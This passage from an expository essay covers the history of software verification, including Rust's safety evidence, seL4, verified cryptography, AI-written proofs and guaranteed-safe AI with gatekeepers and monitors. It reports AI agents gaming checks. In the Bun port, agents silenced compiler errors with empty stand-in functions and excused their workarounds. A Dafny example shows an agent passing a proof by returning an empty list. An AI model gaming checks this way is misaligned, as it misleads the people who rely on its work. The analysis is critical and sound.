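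The theorem covers λRust, a smaller language that Jung and colleagues designed to capture Rust's central features. Nobody had written a formal description of the full language. λRust leaves out traits, which let different types share an interface, and the faster, less strictly ordered memory accesses that some of the real libraries use. It also omits the clean-up that follows a panic and the automatic clean-up of values, which had already caused soundness bugs. The proofs about Java had a similar gap, since their models had no null. But Jung and colleagues list which omissions could threaten safety, much as Amin and Tate had asked of such work. Their model was also close enough to Rust to expose a previously unknown bug in its standard library, which had allowed several tasks to share access to a locked value even when the value's type was safe for only one task at a time.

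The real compiler has had soundness bugs as well. One reported in 2015 was still open in 2024, when a half-joking library called cve-rs used it to cause memory errors entirely in safe Rust. The compiler infers from the type of a function's input that one borrow outlasts another, but fails to enforce that condition when the program gives the function a more general type. The program can then treat a short-lived borrow as permanent. Programmers are unlikely to write such code by accident, so the bug matters more to anyone who relies on the compiler to make a stranger's code harmless.

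### Why Cyclone did not spread

Rust followed earlier attempts at a safe alternative to C, including Vault (2001) and Cyclone (2002), a safe dialect of C. Several later research languages used types to control ownership. Jung and colleagues observe that none of these languages reached mainstream use. C++ has features that encourage ownership, but its type system is too weak to enforce it.

Their explanation is that no type system can both check programs automatically and accept every safe low-level trick. Some earlier languages rejected code that programmers wanted to write, while others could express it but required programmers to supply proofs. Rust's designers kept the basic rule simple and left the difficult cases to libraries that contain unsafe code. Most programmers can use a lock or a shared list from these libraries without knowing the argument for its safety.

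The option to write unsafe code plausibly helped Rust, but earlier languages that had it did not replace C. Modula-3 had unsafe modules in the 1980s, and C# has had unsafe blocks since its first version. Both rely on a garbage collector, which rules them out for much of the work that C does. Rust combined the option with manual control over memory, and Mozilla paid for its development and used it in Firefox. Because Rust is the only such success, we can't tell how much each of these advantages contributed.

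### Google's Android figures

The best published data on Rust in use comes from Android. Android's undated page *Memory safety*, which predates the latest figures, attributes more than 60 per cent of high-severity vulnerabilities to memory errors and says that C, C++ and assembly make up over 70 per cent of the platform's code. Google considered it infeasible to rewrite all of that code, so from Android 12 onwards it offered Rust for new code.

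Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that memory errors had fallen below 20 per cent of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. The share could fall this far without a rewrite of old code because a large part of the vulnerabilities come from new code, while people gradually find and fix the flaws in old code. However, the share is an awkward measure because it also falls when researchers find more flaws of other kinds. If a system has 50 memory flaws among 100 vulnerabilities, and the number of other flaws rises from 50 to 200, the memory share drops to 20 per cent even though the number of memory flaws is unchanged.

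Vander Stoep also compared how Rust and C++ changes fared with Google's own Android developers, many of whom write both languages.

| Measure | Rust compared with C++ |
|---|---|
| Revisions during review, changes of similar size | about 20% fewer |
| Time in code review | about 25% less |
| Rollbacks of medium and large changes | about a quarter of the rate |

In a rollback, developers withdraw a change they had accepted, usually because it broke something. Xie and colleagues had expected sound tools to spread where soundness took users almost no extra time, and these figures suggest that Rust may even save time. But code-review time starts only when a programmer submits a change, so the table omits hours spent satisfying the compiler beforehand. Google also did not assign the work at random. If teams chose Rust for new, self-contained components and C++ for repairs to tangled old ones,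 the Rust changes would have been easier to review in any language.

Google also came close to shipping a memory error in Rust. Unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library that decodes images, could write past the end of a block of memory. Google fixed the flaw before any public release but gave it an official vulnerability number, CVE-2025-48530, so that its partners would treat the repair as urgent. Attackers could not have exploited it on devices with Scudo, Android's default memory allocator, which surrounds large blocks with memory that the program can't access. A write into that memory crashes the program at once instead of silently damaging other data. Such a crash helped Google identify the flaw, but the crash report didn't make clear that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the engineers down.

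### One flaw in five million lines

Android then had about 5 million lines of Rust, so this single flaw gives a density of 0.2 flaws per million lines. Vander Stoep puts the historical density in Android's C and C++ at about 1,000 per million lines and describes the improvement as more than a thousandfold. Taken at face value, the two densities differ by a factor of 5,000.

One flaw in 5 million lines of Rust is very little data. If flaws are found independently and at a steady average rate, the 95 per cent Poisson interval for a count of one is 0.025 to 5.57 expected flaws, or roughly 0.005 to 1.1 per million lines. Even at the upper end, Rust's density would be about 900 times lower than that of C and C++. Chance variation in the count therefore can't explain the difference, but an unfair comparison could explain some of it.

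The comparison favours Rust partly because much of Android's Rust code is only a few years old, while people have had many years to find flaws in its C and C++. If nine in ten of the flaws in the Rust code are still undiscovered, the factor falls from 5,000 to 500.

The choice of projects probably affects the comparison too. In 2022 Google gave a similar density for many of its C and C++ components, such as media, Bluetooth and short-range radio. These handle untrusted data and attract intense scrutiny, so they may well be worse than Android's average C code, whereas the Rust total covers the whole platform. But Google has also used Rust for risky work such as decoding images, so the two sets of code may differ less than this suggests.

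Detection effort is the hardest of the three to judge. Researchers have built tools and habits around C for decades, and anyone hunting for a memory error has good reason to start there. More searching could change the figures for both languages. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google's fixes that month included one for a critical flaw that let an attacker run code without any action by the user. *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports another 85 vulnerabilities fixed in a December update. Breaking down such large batches by language would test Rust's vulnerability density much better than a single flaw from 2025.

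Suppose age exaggerates the advantage tenfold, the choice of projects fivefold and detection effort twofold. Together, these corrections would reduce the factor of 5,000 to 50, and the cautious factor of 900 to 9. They are guesses, and fairly harsh ones. Rust would still have an advantage, but not a thousandfold one. Even a much lower density of flaws leaves some for an attacker to look for, and an attacker needs only one.

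The same data help answer whether unsafe Rust is as dangerous as C. About 200,000 lines of Android's Rust, or 4 per cent, are inside `unsafe` blocks. At the historical density for C and C++, those lines would contain about 200 memory flaws, and Google had found one. Vander Stoep suggests that this is because most of Rust's checks still apply there, programmers keep unsafe code in small units they can reason about, and reviewers read it with extra care. The last reason may depend on how little unsafe code there is, since a project with ten times as much could hardly give every block the same attention.

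### Rust in the Linux kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and an error there can expose everything else on the machine. Linux accepted its first Rust code in version 6.1, in December 2022, and its developers stopped calling Rust experimental three years later. Vander Stoep reports that Android's 6.12 kernel was its first to enable Rust and included Google's first Rust driver for production use. Google is also working with the chip designer Arm and the consultancy Collabora on a Rust driver for graphics processors.

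Kernel code in Rust constantly calls C code and shares data with it, so its safety depends on C functions that the Rust compiler doesn't check. Programmers wrap these functions in Rust libraries that use unsafe code internally and expose ordinary safe functions.

The Linux kernel's first official vulnerability in Rust code, CVE-2025-68260, came in December 2025. It was in the Rust version of Binder, the driver Android apps use to exchange messages. An `unsafe` block removed an item from a linked list, in which each item holds the addresses of its neighbours. A comment beside the block said this was safe because the item could only be in one particular list or in none. This was the right condition to check, but it was false, because another function locked the list, moved all the items to a temporary list, then released the lock and continued working through them. Two tasks could then change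 the same addresses at once and crash the kernel.

The kernel's maintainers published 159 vulnerabilities in C code on the same day, a contrast that Rust's supporters welcomed. The counts are weak evidence of how many vulnerabilities each language had relative to its amount of code, because Rust accounted for one of the 160 vulnerabilities, or about 0.6 per cent, and for well under 1 per cent of the kernel. A single day's list is also not a fair basis for judging either language.

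### Bun's port by AI agents

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language that, like C, leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) lists recent crashes and leaks, many of them caused by using memory after freeing it or freeing it twice. The AI company Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and in May 2026 Sumner used Anthropic's model Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at a time, and at least two copies checked the code written by each of the others assigned to write it. The new version passed Bun's tests on every platform after 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

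The first full translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents worked through as a list of tasks. At one point they removed errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty stand-ins, just as an agent can silence TypeScript's type checker with `any`. They also wrote long comments to excuse their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the practice stopped within hours.

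By July the port contained about 13,000 uses of `unsafe`, covering some 27,000 of 780,000 lines, or 3.5 per cent, which is close to Android's share. About 78 per cent of the blocks were a single line, typically a pointer from C++ or a call to a C library. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI produced in May, had counted 13,365 blocks and estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code and some 4,000 would have to stay. The blog post *slopcoding at 90k github stars* gives about 3,000 blocks in 450,000 lines for Deno, a rival also written in Rust, which is less than half Bun's rate per line. The audit notes that Deno keeps its connection to a C++ engine in a separate package, so the comparison understates Deno's use of `unsafe`.

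The number of blocks matters less than whether safe code can misuse them, and in May it could. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* describes an example that amounts to this:

```rust
let path = PathString::init(&text);
drop(text);        // frees the text
path.slice();      // reads it anyway
```

None of these lines needs `unsafe`. The compiler would normally reject the program because `path` borrows from `text` and outlasts it, but unsafe code inside PathString had discarded the lifetime that connected the two. According to Abhay's KB's *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), the proposed repair was to mark the function as unsafe, which would make callers responsible for keeping the text alive, as they had been in Zig. The audit identified other functions like this one, and repairing them was the first of its eight steps, ahead of reducing the number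 of blocks.

The compiler missed a similar error at the boundary between Rust and C. The port passed an object to a C library that would close it a moment later and then free it. Rust freed the object immediately, when its owner went out of scope, so the library would have used freed memory and then freed it again. A reviewing agent caught this before the merge. The fix leaked the object on the Rust side and let the library free it.

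After the merge, users and developers found 19 regressions, errors that the old version did not have. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, agents had put an essential step inside a check that Rust removes from release builds, so the step never ran. Rust's memory-safety rules do not cover this kind of error. In another case, the port inherited an off-by-one error from the Zig code. The Zig version for macOS and Linux had no bounds checks and could have written past the end of an array, whereas the Rust version stopped with a panic.

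By Sumner's count, the Rust version of Bun fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, the Rust version used 609 megabytes of memory, down from 6,745 for the Zig version. Rust's automatic clean-up clearly helped, since an earlier attempt to fix the memory leaks in Zig had looked too risky to merge. But the team also added leak detection, 11 rounds of security review and constant automated testing, so the compiler does not account for all of the improvement. Andrew Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, disputes the diagnosis and says the main problem was the quality of Bun's code. Both have an interest in the dispute, since Kelley created Zig and Sumner works for the company whose model did the translation.

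Some outside evidence suggests that Bun's Rust port works. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has used it since June, which Willison (2026) confirmed by inspecting his own copy. Bun (2026) announced the first stable release in Rust on 20 August. The database company Prisma found that the port behaved better than the Zig version under Prisma's own conditions, but said the unsafe code still needed auditing.

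Two months after the release, The Hacker News' *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE Also Affects Bun, Python* (2026) reported a flaw in a widely used decompression library. The library is written in C, so translating Bun into Rust had not removed the flaw. *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026) reports that Bun 1.4.4 included a corrected decoder.

Still, the port changes the economics of adopting a stricter checker. By Sumner's figures, translation cost about 31 cents per line of Zig, whereas Google had considered rewriting old code too expensive. That figure excludes the later security reviews and the work of removing some 9,300 unsafe blocks.

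## Full verification of small systems, and AI-written proofs, 2009 to 2026

Rust's compiler establishes one property of programs with millions of lines, but over the same years a few groups proved nearly everything about programs of a few thousand lines.

### seL4

The best known of these programs is seL4, a microkernel, or operating-system kernel reduced to the few jobs that only a kernel can do. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a proof that the kernel's C code always follows a specification of what it should do. The proof assistant Isabelle checked every step.

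The team described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification states what each request to the kernel does, an executable specification adds data structures and algorithms, and the C code is what runs. The proof shows that each level refines the one above it, meaning that the upper level allows everything the lower level does. For example, when the kernel chooses which task to run next, the abstract specification allows any task that is ready, while the lower levels take tasks from queues in order of priority. This is a refinement only if the kernel never picks a task that isn't ready, so the team had to prove an invariant about the queues and show that no other operation in the kernel breaks it. They proved more than 150 invariants, which took 80 per cent of the effort of connecting the two specifications.

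Student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the proof uncovered another 144.

Writing seL4's abstract specification took about four person-months, and designing and programming the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. Nine of those person-years went into reusable tools and libraries. The other 11, spent on seL4 itself, were 33 times the effort of writing the specification, well above the factor of ten that Jackson and Wing estimated in 1996. At $150,000 per person-year, the whole proof would have cost $3 million, or about $345 per line of C. Klein and colleagues expected a similar kernel to need only six person-years of proof. They also compared their costs with those of high-grade security certification, which an industry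 rule of thumb puts at $10,000 a line. At that rate, certifying seL4 would cost $87 million and provide far less assurance.

The proof was feasible partly because the kernel was simple, much as Astrée worked because its developers restricted the programs it would accept. seL4 ran on one processor with interrupts mostly switched off, and it left device drivers and memory allocation decisions to ordinary programs, which the proof does not cover. It was still nearly as fast as a rival kernel at passing a message between programs, taking 224 processor cycles against 206 for the rival's hand-written assembly, although the verified code did not yet include the fast route used for this measurement.

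The seL4 theorem assumed that the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly and 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, therefore counted only 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C as verified. The blog microkerneldude explains that a later proof removed the need to trust the compiler by showing that the kernel's machine code matches the C. Klein, Andronick and colleagues added proofs about access control and information flow in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*.

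Each new processor design needs additional proofs. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on seL4, announced in August 2026 that it had finished the security proofs for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design used in most phones. The proofs show that one program cannot learn another's data through the kernel without permission. They do not cover attacks that infer a secret from how long an operation takes.

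### Attempts to break verified software

Hoare's 1969 proofs applied only where the compiler obeyed his axioms. CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, fills that gap with a proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C source requires. Researchers used Csmith, which generates random C programs, to look for programs that CompCert and other compilers translated wrongly. By early 2011, after about six CPU-years of testing, CompCert was the only compiler in which they could find no such errors, a result quoted in seL4's account of its own proofs. Csmith had found errors in earlier versions of CompCert, but only in parts that the proof did not cover. This is unusually good evidence for what a proof achieves, because the testers had no stake in CompCert and tested the other compilers the same way.

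DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested verified software against human attackers in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). It hired a red team of professional penetration testers. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they broke into an ordinary quadcopter through an unpatched flaw in its video camera, overwrote the encryption keys for its radio link, and flew it back to their own base. They could not do the same to the version built with formal methods.

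DARPA then moved to a much larger aircraft, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019), the red team compromised the original version in 2013. It later attacked the secured version in flight, using rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attack compromised some subsystems but could not affect the aircraft's safe operation.

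Cofer (2018) reports that the attackers had the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and binaries to help them. But they worked as "friendly adversaries", reporting what they found so that the developers could fix it before the next round, which a real attacker would not do. Failed attacks are also evidence only about the methods the attackers thought of trying.

The helicopter shows how a small proof can protect a much larger system. Its developers built the secured design on seL4, which kept the programs apart, so the attackers could take over the camera software without reaching the flight controls, even though the developers had not verified all of the helicopter's software.

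### Verified arithmetic in every browser

Verified cryptography displaced its unverified rivals, which seL4 and CompCert did not do. In 2017 Firefox began using code from HACL*, a library whose developers write each algorithm together with its proof in a language called F* and then translate the algorithm into C. Google's encryption library BoringSSL, which Chrome uses, adopted code from Fiat-Crypto, a tool from MIT. Given a prime number and a processor's word size, Fiat-Crypto generates arithmetic code with a proof that the code computes the right result. Python has since adopted parts of HACL*.

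One common method browsers use to agree on secret keys works with remainders after division by the prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Division is slow, so programs use a shortcut, which also works for the small prime 13, or 16 − 3. Dividing 16 by 13 leaves 3, so a program can replace every 16 with a 3. To multiply 11 by 7, it computes 77, which is 4 × 16 + 13, and replaces this with 4 × 3 + 13 = 25. That is still too large for four bits, so it repeats the step, replacing 16 + 9 with 3 + 9 = 12, the right answer. A program that skips the repeat and keeps only the lowest four bits of 25 wrongly gets 9.

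With a 255-bit prime, such leftovers can be so rare that random tests would practically never produce one, though an attacker may be able to calculate an input that does. Testing is therefore weak here, but the specification is a line of school mathematics that never changes, unlike the specification for the railway payroll that De Millo and colleagues described.

This is the main counterexample to the view that only weak guarantees spread. The property is full functional correctness, and billions of people rely on it without knowing. Developers replaced one small component with a verified one that was about as fast, without having to verify the whole browser, and every website that used it benefited. A proof that costs $3 million comes to a tenth of a cent per person if three billion people use the component, and to $10,000 each if 300 do. The proof covers only that component, so a memory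 error elsewhere in the browser can still expose the keys. The browser makers also translate the verified C with ordinary compilers, so the guarantee depends on those compilers being correct.

### What AI provers can do

If proofs took almost no effort to write, developers could justify them even for components without billions of users. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models. It doesn't matter if a model produces nonsense, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

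The first large tests gave mixed results. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for a program and a proof for each. Models succeeded on 82 per cent of those in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. In Dafny and in Verus, which checks Rust code, the programmer supplies hints such as loop invariants and an automatic prover completes the proof. A Lean proof has to include more of the steps.

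Each language was tested on a different set of problems, so the three rates are not a fair comparison. *AlgoVeri* (2026) uses the same classical algorithms as problems in all three. It calls the difficulty in Dafny and Verus a syntax barrier and the difficulty in Lean a search barrier, since in Lean the model has to find the proof itself. Textbook algorithms are also short and self-contained, whereas a proof about working software relies on definitions spread across many files. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) therefore also uses Dalek Bench, in which models complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing project.

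These 2025 scores are a poor guide to what models can do now. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 160 years old, in 17.4 million lines of Lean that six checkers accepted.

Proofs also now take much less human labour. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found an early version of the agent Claude Code surprisingly good at such proofs, but it still needed an expert to act as its project manager. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes a later attempt with much less guidance. Dmitriy Traytel, an Isabelle expert, asked Claude to prove the main theorem of an article on financial mathematics, a subject he says he knows nothing about, and mostly just encouraged it to keep going. Claude completed the proof in three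 weeks on a personal subscription, writing over 100,000 lines. The seL4 team had averaged about 10,000 lines of Isabelle per person-year, so one person working at that rate would have needed ten years to write as much. The comparison somewhat overstates Claude's productivity, since the seL4 team also had to build its tools and a longer proof is not a better one.

The largest efforts to verify software appeared in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Dino Distefano, one of its authors, co-founded the company that first sold Infer.

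The project started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program random data and check for crashes. The team converted these tests into specifications, so that instead of testing a few million inputs, they could prove that no input under 64 megabytes causes a crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq. A program of 18,000 machine instructions takes about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

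Google's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) went beyond ruling out crashes and proved security properties of libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. One is forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals today's keys still cannot read yesterday's messages. A human guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then found the proofs on their own.

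| Project | What the proof covers | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, Klein and colleagues | full behaviour of 7,500 lines of C | 200,000 |
| Traytel | one theorem in financial mathematics | over 100,000 |
| Anthropic and Theorem | no crashes, from 239 starting points in 123 libraries | about 180 million |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | security of Signal's encryption code | about 6.5 million |

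Anthropic and Theorem proved far more lines of code than anyone had before, but for most of the 123 libraries they proved only that the library never crashes, which does not rule out wrong answers. They could get that specification from fuzz tests with almost no work, whereas nobody had written down what most of the libraries should compute. Where a fuller specification existed, they could use it. For example, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. Static analysers had likewise spread when their users did not have to write the specification.

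### A sorting program that passes its proof

Suppose a company asks an AI agent for a sorting program with a proof, and gives it this specification in Dafny. The agent writes only the line between the braces.

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

Here `a` is the list to sort, `b` is the result and `|b|` is its length. The `ensures` line requires that no item be larger than a later one. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no positions `i` and `j` that could break the rule, so the program meets the specification and Dafny accepts it. The proof is correct, but the company forgot to require that the result contain the same elements as the input.

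The omission is harder to repair than it looks. In the table below, the input is [3, 1, 3], and each row includes the requirements of the rows above it.

| Requirement added | A wrong result that still passes |
|---|---|
| the result is in order | [ ] |
| it has as many items as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| each of its items occurs in the input | [3, 3, 3] |
| each item of the input occurs in it | [1, 1, 3] |
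| each value occurs equally often in both | none |

Only the last version forces the right answer, [1, 3, 3]. Even then, a program that takes a year to sort three numbers passes.

A human programmer would probably have written a real sorting program whichever version of the specification the company used, because programmers know what sorting means. An agent that needs only an accepted proof has a reason to return an empty list if the specification allows it, just as the agents that translated Bun removed compiler errors by putting in empty stand-ins. AI-written programs therefore need better specifications than human-written ones. A simple precaution is to check that the specification accepts [1, 3, 3] and rejects a few wrong results. This would catch all four faulty versions above, but it works only when somebody already knows the right answer.

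Something similar happens in mathematics. OpenAI published 722 AI-written papers in October 2026, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (13 per cent) did not state the theorem that their paper claimed. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) concludes that Lean code is still an important signal, but that readers should run some tests first if an AI wrote it. In many cases, including OpenAI's papers, nobody had yet run such tests systematically.

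Klein and colleagues had conceded much the same about seL4. They agreed that, as a cynic might say, their proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. But they argued that the abstract specification was easier to reason about, and a third as long as the C code when both were written in the same notation. Chaudhuri and colleagues defend their work in a similar way. Their 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions, so a reviewer can ignore more than 99 per cent of the text. Those 26,000 lines are still about three times the length of seL4's C code.

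### The model and the real machine

A proof about software applies to a mathematical model of a computer. Anthropic and Theorem modelled a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most PCs and servers use x86 processors and most phones use Arm, so they run different machine code, produced by another compiler or by the same one with different settings. The proof does not automatically carry over to that code. It also doesn't cover dynamic linking (loading shared libraries as a program starts), errors in how simultaneous tasks interact, or hardware faults.

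Other projects are closer to the machines people use. Google's model describes AArch64. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers the whole run of a Linux program on x86. Because these proofs are about machine code, they don't require trusting the compiler.

A model of software can also be wrong. Anthropic's team generated an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved in Verus that it matches a formal description of how CPython, the standard version, behaves. No proof could show that the description matched the real CPython, so the team tested this by running more than 1.7 million random programs through both the interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases.

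The proof checker can also have bugs, although Kleppmann had described it as a small, verified program that would be virtually impossible to fool. In August 2026 Lean's developers published two reports on soundness bugs in its kernel, the part that checks proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes their response. Claude, under close human supervision, wrote a new kernel and proved it consistent, assuming that standard set theory is. The official kernel checked that proof. Compiler bugs could still undermine the new kernel, so the team also made a Rust version, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in two unrelated compilers. Users can now check a proof with all the kernels at once. An accidental bug in the checker is therefore a smaller worry than a faulty specification, which a second checker would not catch.

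### Whether cheap proof makes partial checks unnecessary

Optimists expect AI to make verification practical for more developers. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI automates proof, developers can show that vulnerabilities are absent instead of racing to repair each one. Kleppmann adds that AI makes proof more necessary, because he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Automated proof would also answer an old objection from De Millo and colleagues that a proof may no longer apply once the program changes, because an agent can write a new one overnight.

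Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* includes a more cautious plan to verify widely used programs of under 200,000 lines and arrange beforehand for people to adopt the verified versions. That would extend the success of verified cryptography to programs up to 23 times as long as seL4.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) reply that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. They discuss how Boris Cherny of Anthropic used a couple of short prompts to have Claude describe one of the company's software kits in Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They accept that the bugs were real but say such a run does not yet show whether the code is correct. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells expertise in verification, as Galois does, so both sides have a commercial interest.

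The doubters are right about what work remains, but for some programs there is little of it. Without the proof, seL4 would have taken under three person-years instead of more than 22. But a kernel is a favourable case because it does only a few things and its interface rarely changes. The specification of a payroll system with 3,000 pay rates might be nearly as long as the program, and somebody would have to keep it up to date.

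An existing program can sometimes serve as the specification. In *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, Fonseca describes how an agent from the company Harmonic proved that a faster version of a C library for very large numbers gives the same results as the original. The faster version will therefore also reproduce any mistakes in the original.

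## Guaranteed-safe AI and the narrowing of its main programme, 2023 to 2026

Guaranteed-safe AI is an attempt to extend mathematical proof from software to the effects of AI systems on the world. While a proof about a compression library needs a mathematical model of a processor, a proof that an AI system will not black out a town also needs a model of the electricity grid and of the people who use it.

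### The strong claim of 2023

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) called mathematical proof the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks). They argued that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Checking a proof takes little computation, and the check is just as reliable when the proof comes from an untrusted AI.

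Tegmark and Omohundro's plan starts from proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program arrives with a proof that it obeys some rule, such as type safety, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. They wanted such proofs to cover much harder rules, such as never inventing a bioweapon, and they wanted hardware to enforce those rules. Suppose a terrorist wants an AI to design a virus, a laboratory to make it and drones to spread it. The graphics processors that run the AI, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating.

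Tegmark and Omohundro expected that most AI systems in use would not be neural networks, whose inner workings looked too messy to verify. Neural networks would help discover algorithms, which AI would then turn into ordinary code with proofs. People would keep control of the specifications. Specifying a requirement such as "don't drive humanity extinct" could wait, because easier problems were already worth solving. In computer security, for instance, they thought it "quite easy" to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

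A year later, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) described a broader family of approaches. Its 17 authors included Tegmark, Omohundro and Jeannette Wing, who had argued in a 1996 article with Jackson for a less ambitious use of formal methods.

Dalrymple and colleagues argued that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. That car could still fail once per million miles on average, since a car with that failure rate has a 37 per cent chance of completing its first million miles without a failure. Its failure rate could also change after testing if road conditions change, and other drivers may become more aggressive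 once they are used to autonomous cars.

Their alternative has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows, with a proof or a numerical bound, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

### A gatekeeper for a small electricity grid

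Suppose an AI controller sets the output of a town's power station once an hour. The town uses between 40 and 60 megawatts, and a battery covers any shortfall. The station can produce up to 60 megawatts but can raise its output by only 15 megawatts from one hour to the next. It is now producing 45 megawatts, and the battery holds 30 megawatt-hours, enough to cover a 30-megawatt shortfall for one hour.

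The world model is a single equation: the new charge equals the old charge plus output minus demand, where demand may be any number from 40 to 60. The specification is that the battery must never run out, because part of the town would then lose power. A gatekeeper between the AI and the power station allows a proposed output only if the verifier can show that it meets the specification. Otherwise, a simple backup controller takes over and raises the output to 60 as fast as it can.

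The forecast for the next hour is 45 megawatts, so the AI proposes an output of 35 to save fuel. The verifier does not use the forecast. It calculates the lowest charge the model allows, first for that hour and then for the next two hours under the backup controller.

| Proposed output | After 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 3 hours | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 5 | −5 (blackout) | – | reject |
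| 40 | 10 | 5 | 5 | accept |

An output of 35 is safe for the first hour, but the backup controller could then raise it only to 50, which might not be enough. The gatekeeper therefore has to check both that the next step is safe and that the backup can still rescue the town afterwards. With an output of 40, the backup always can. The check uses only the proposed number, so how the AI chose it doesn't matter. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise leave open how the AI system works internally.

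The model gives a range for demand rather than a prediction. The range contains every level that can occur, along with many that will not occur on a given night. This is a sound overapproximation, like the intervals Astrée uses for a program's variables, and it can cause false alarms. If demand was certain to stay below 50 that night, then an output of 35 was safe and the town burned extra fuel unnecessarily. A much wider range, such as 40 to 80, would be useless, because the station cannot produce more than 60 and no plan would pass indefinitely. A narrower range, such as 45 to 55, would let the output of 35 through, and two hours of demand at 60 would then cause a blackout despite a correct proof.

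A world model can also be probabilistic. Formally, it returns a set of probability distributions, and the specification must hold for each of them. Suppose the chance of a shortage is 1 in 1,000 if a local factory leaves its furnace off and 1 in 50 if the furnace is on, and nobody knows how likely the factory is to turn it on. The verifier can prove only that the chance is at most 1 in 50. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way because they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and readable.

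Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor to compare events with the world model while the system runs. If demand reaches 61 megawatts, the proof no longer applies and the backup controller should take over. But the backup cannot depend on the assumption that failed. In their example of a self-driving car, the backup system has a more limited specification and relies on weaker assumptions about its surroundings. The town's backup might cut off some streets so that the hospital keeps its power however high demand rises. The guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor can reveal that it is wrong. Because it may do so too late, they also suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues.

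### Scales of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table shortens their descriptions. The numbers cannot be compared between columns.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none; assumptions are implicit in the training data | none | no quantitative guarantee |
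| 1 | black-box simulator learned from data | human judges' intuitions | ad hoc tests |
| 2 | machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | a standard set of tests |
| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | hand-written, for limited properties | randomised tests built from a template |
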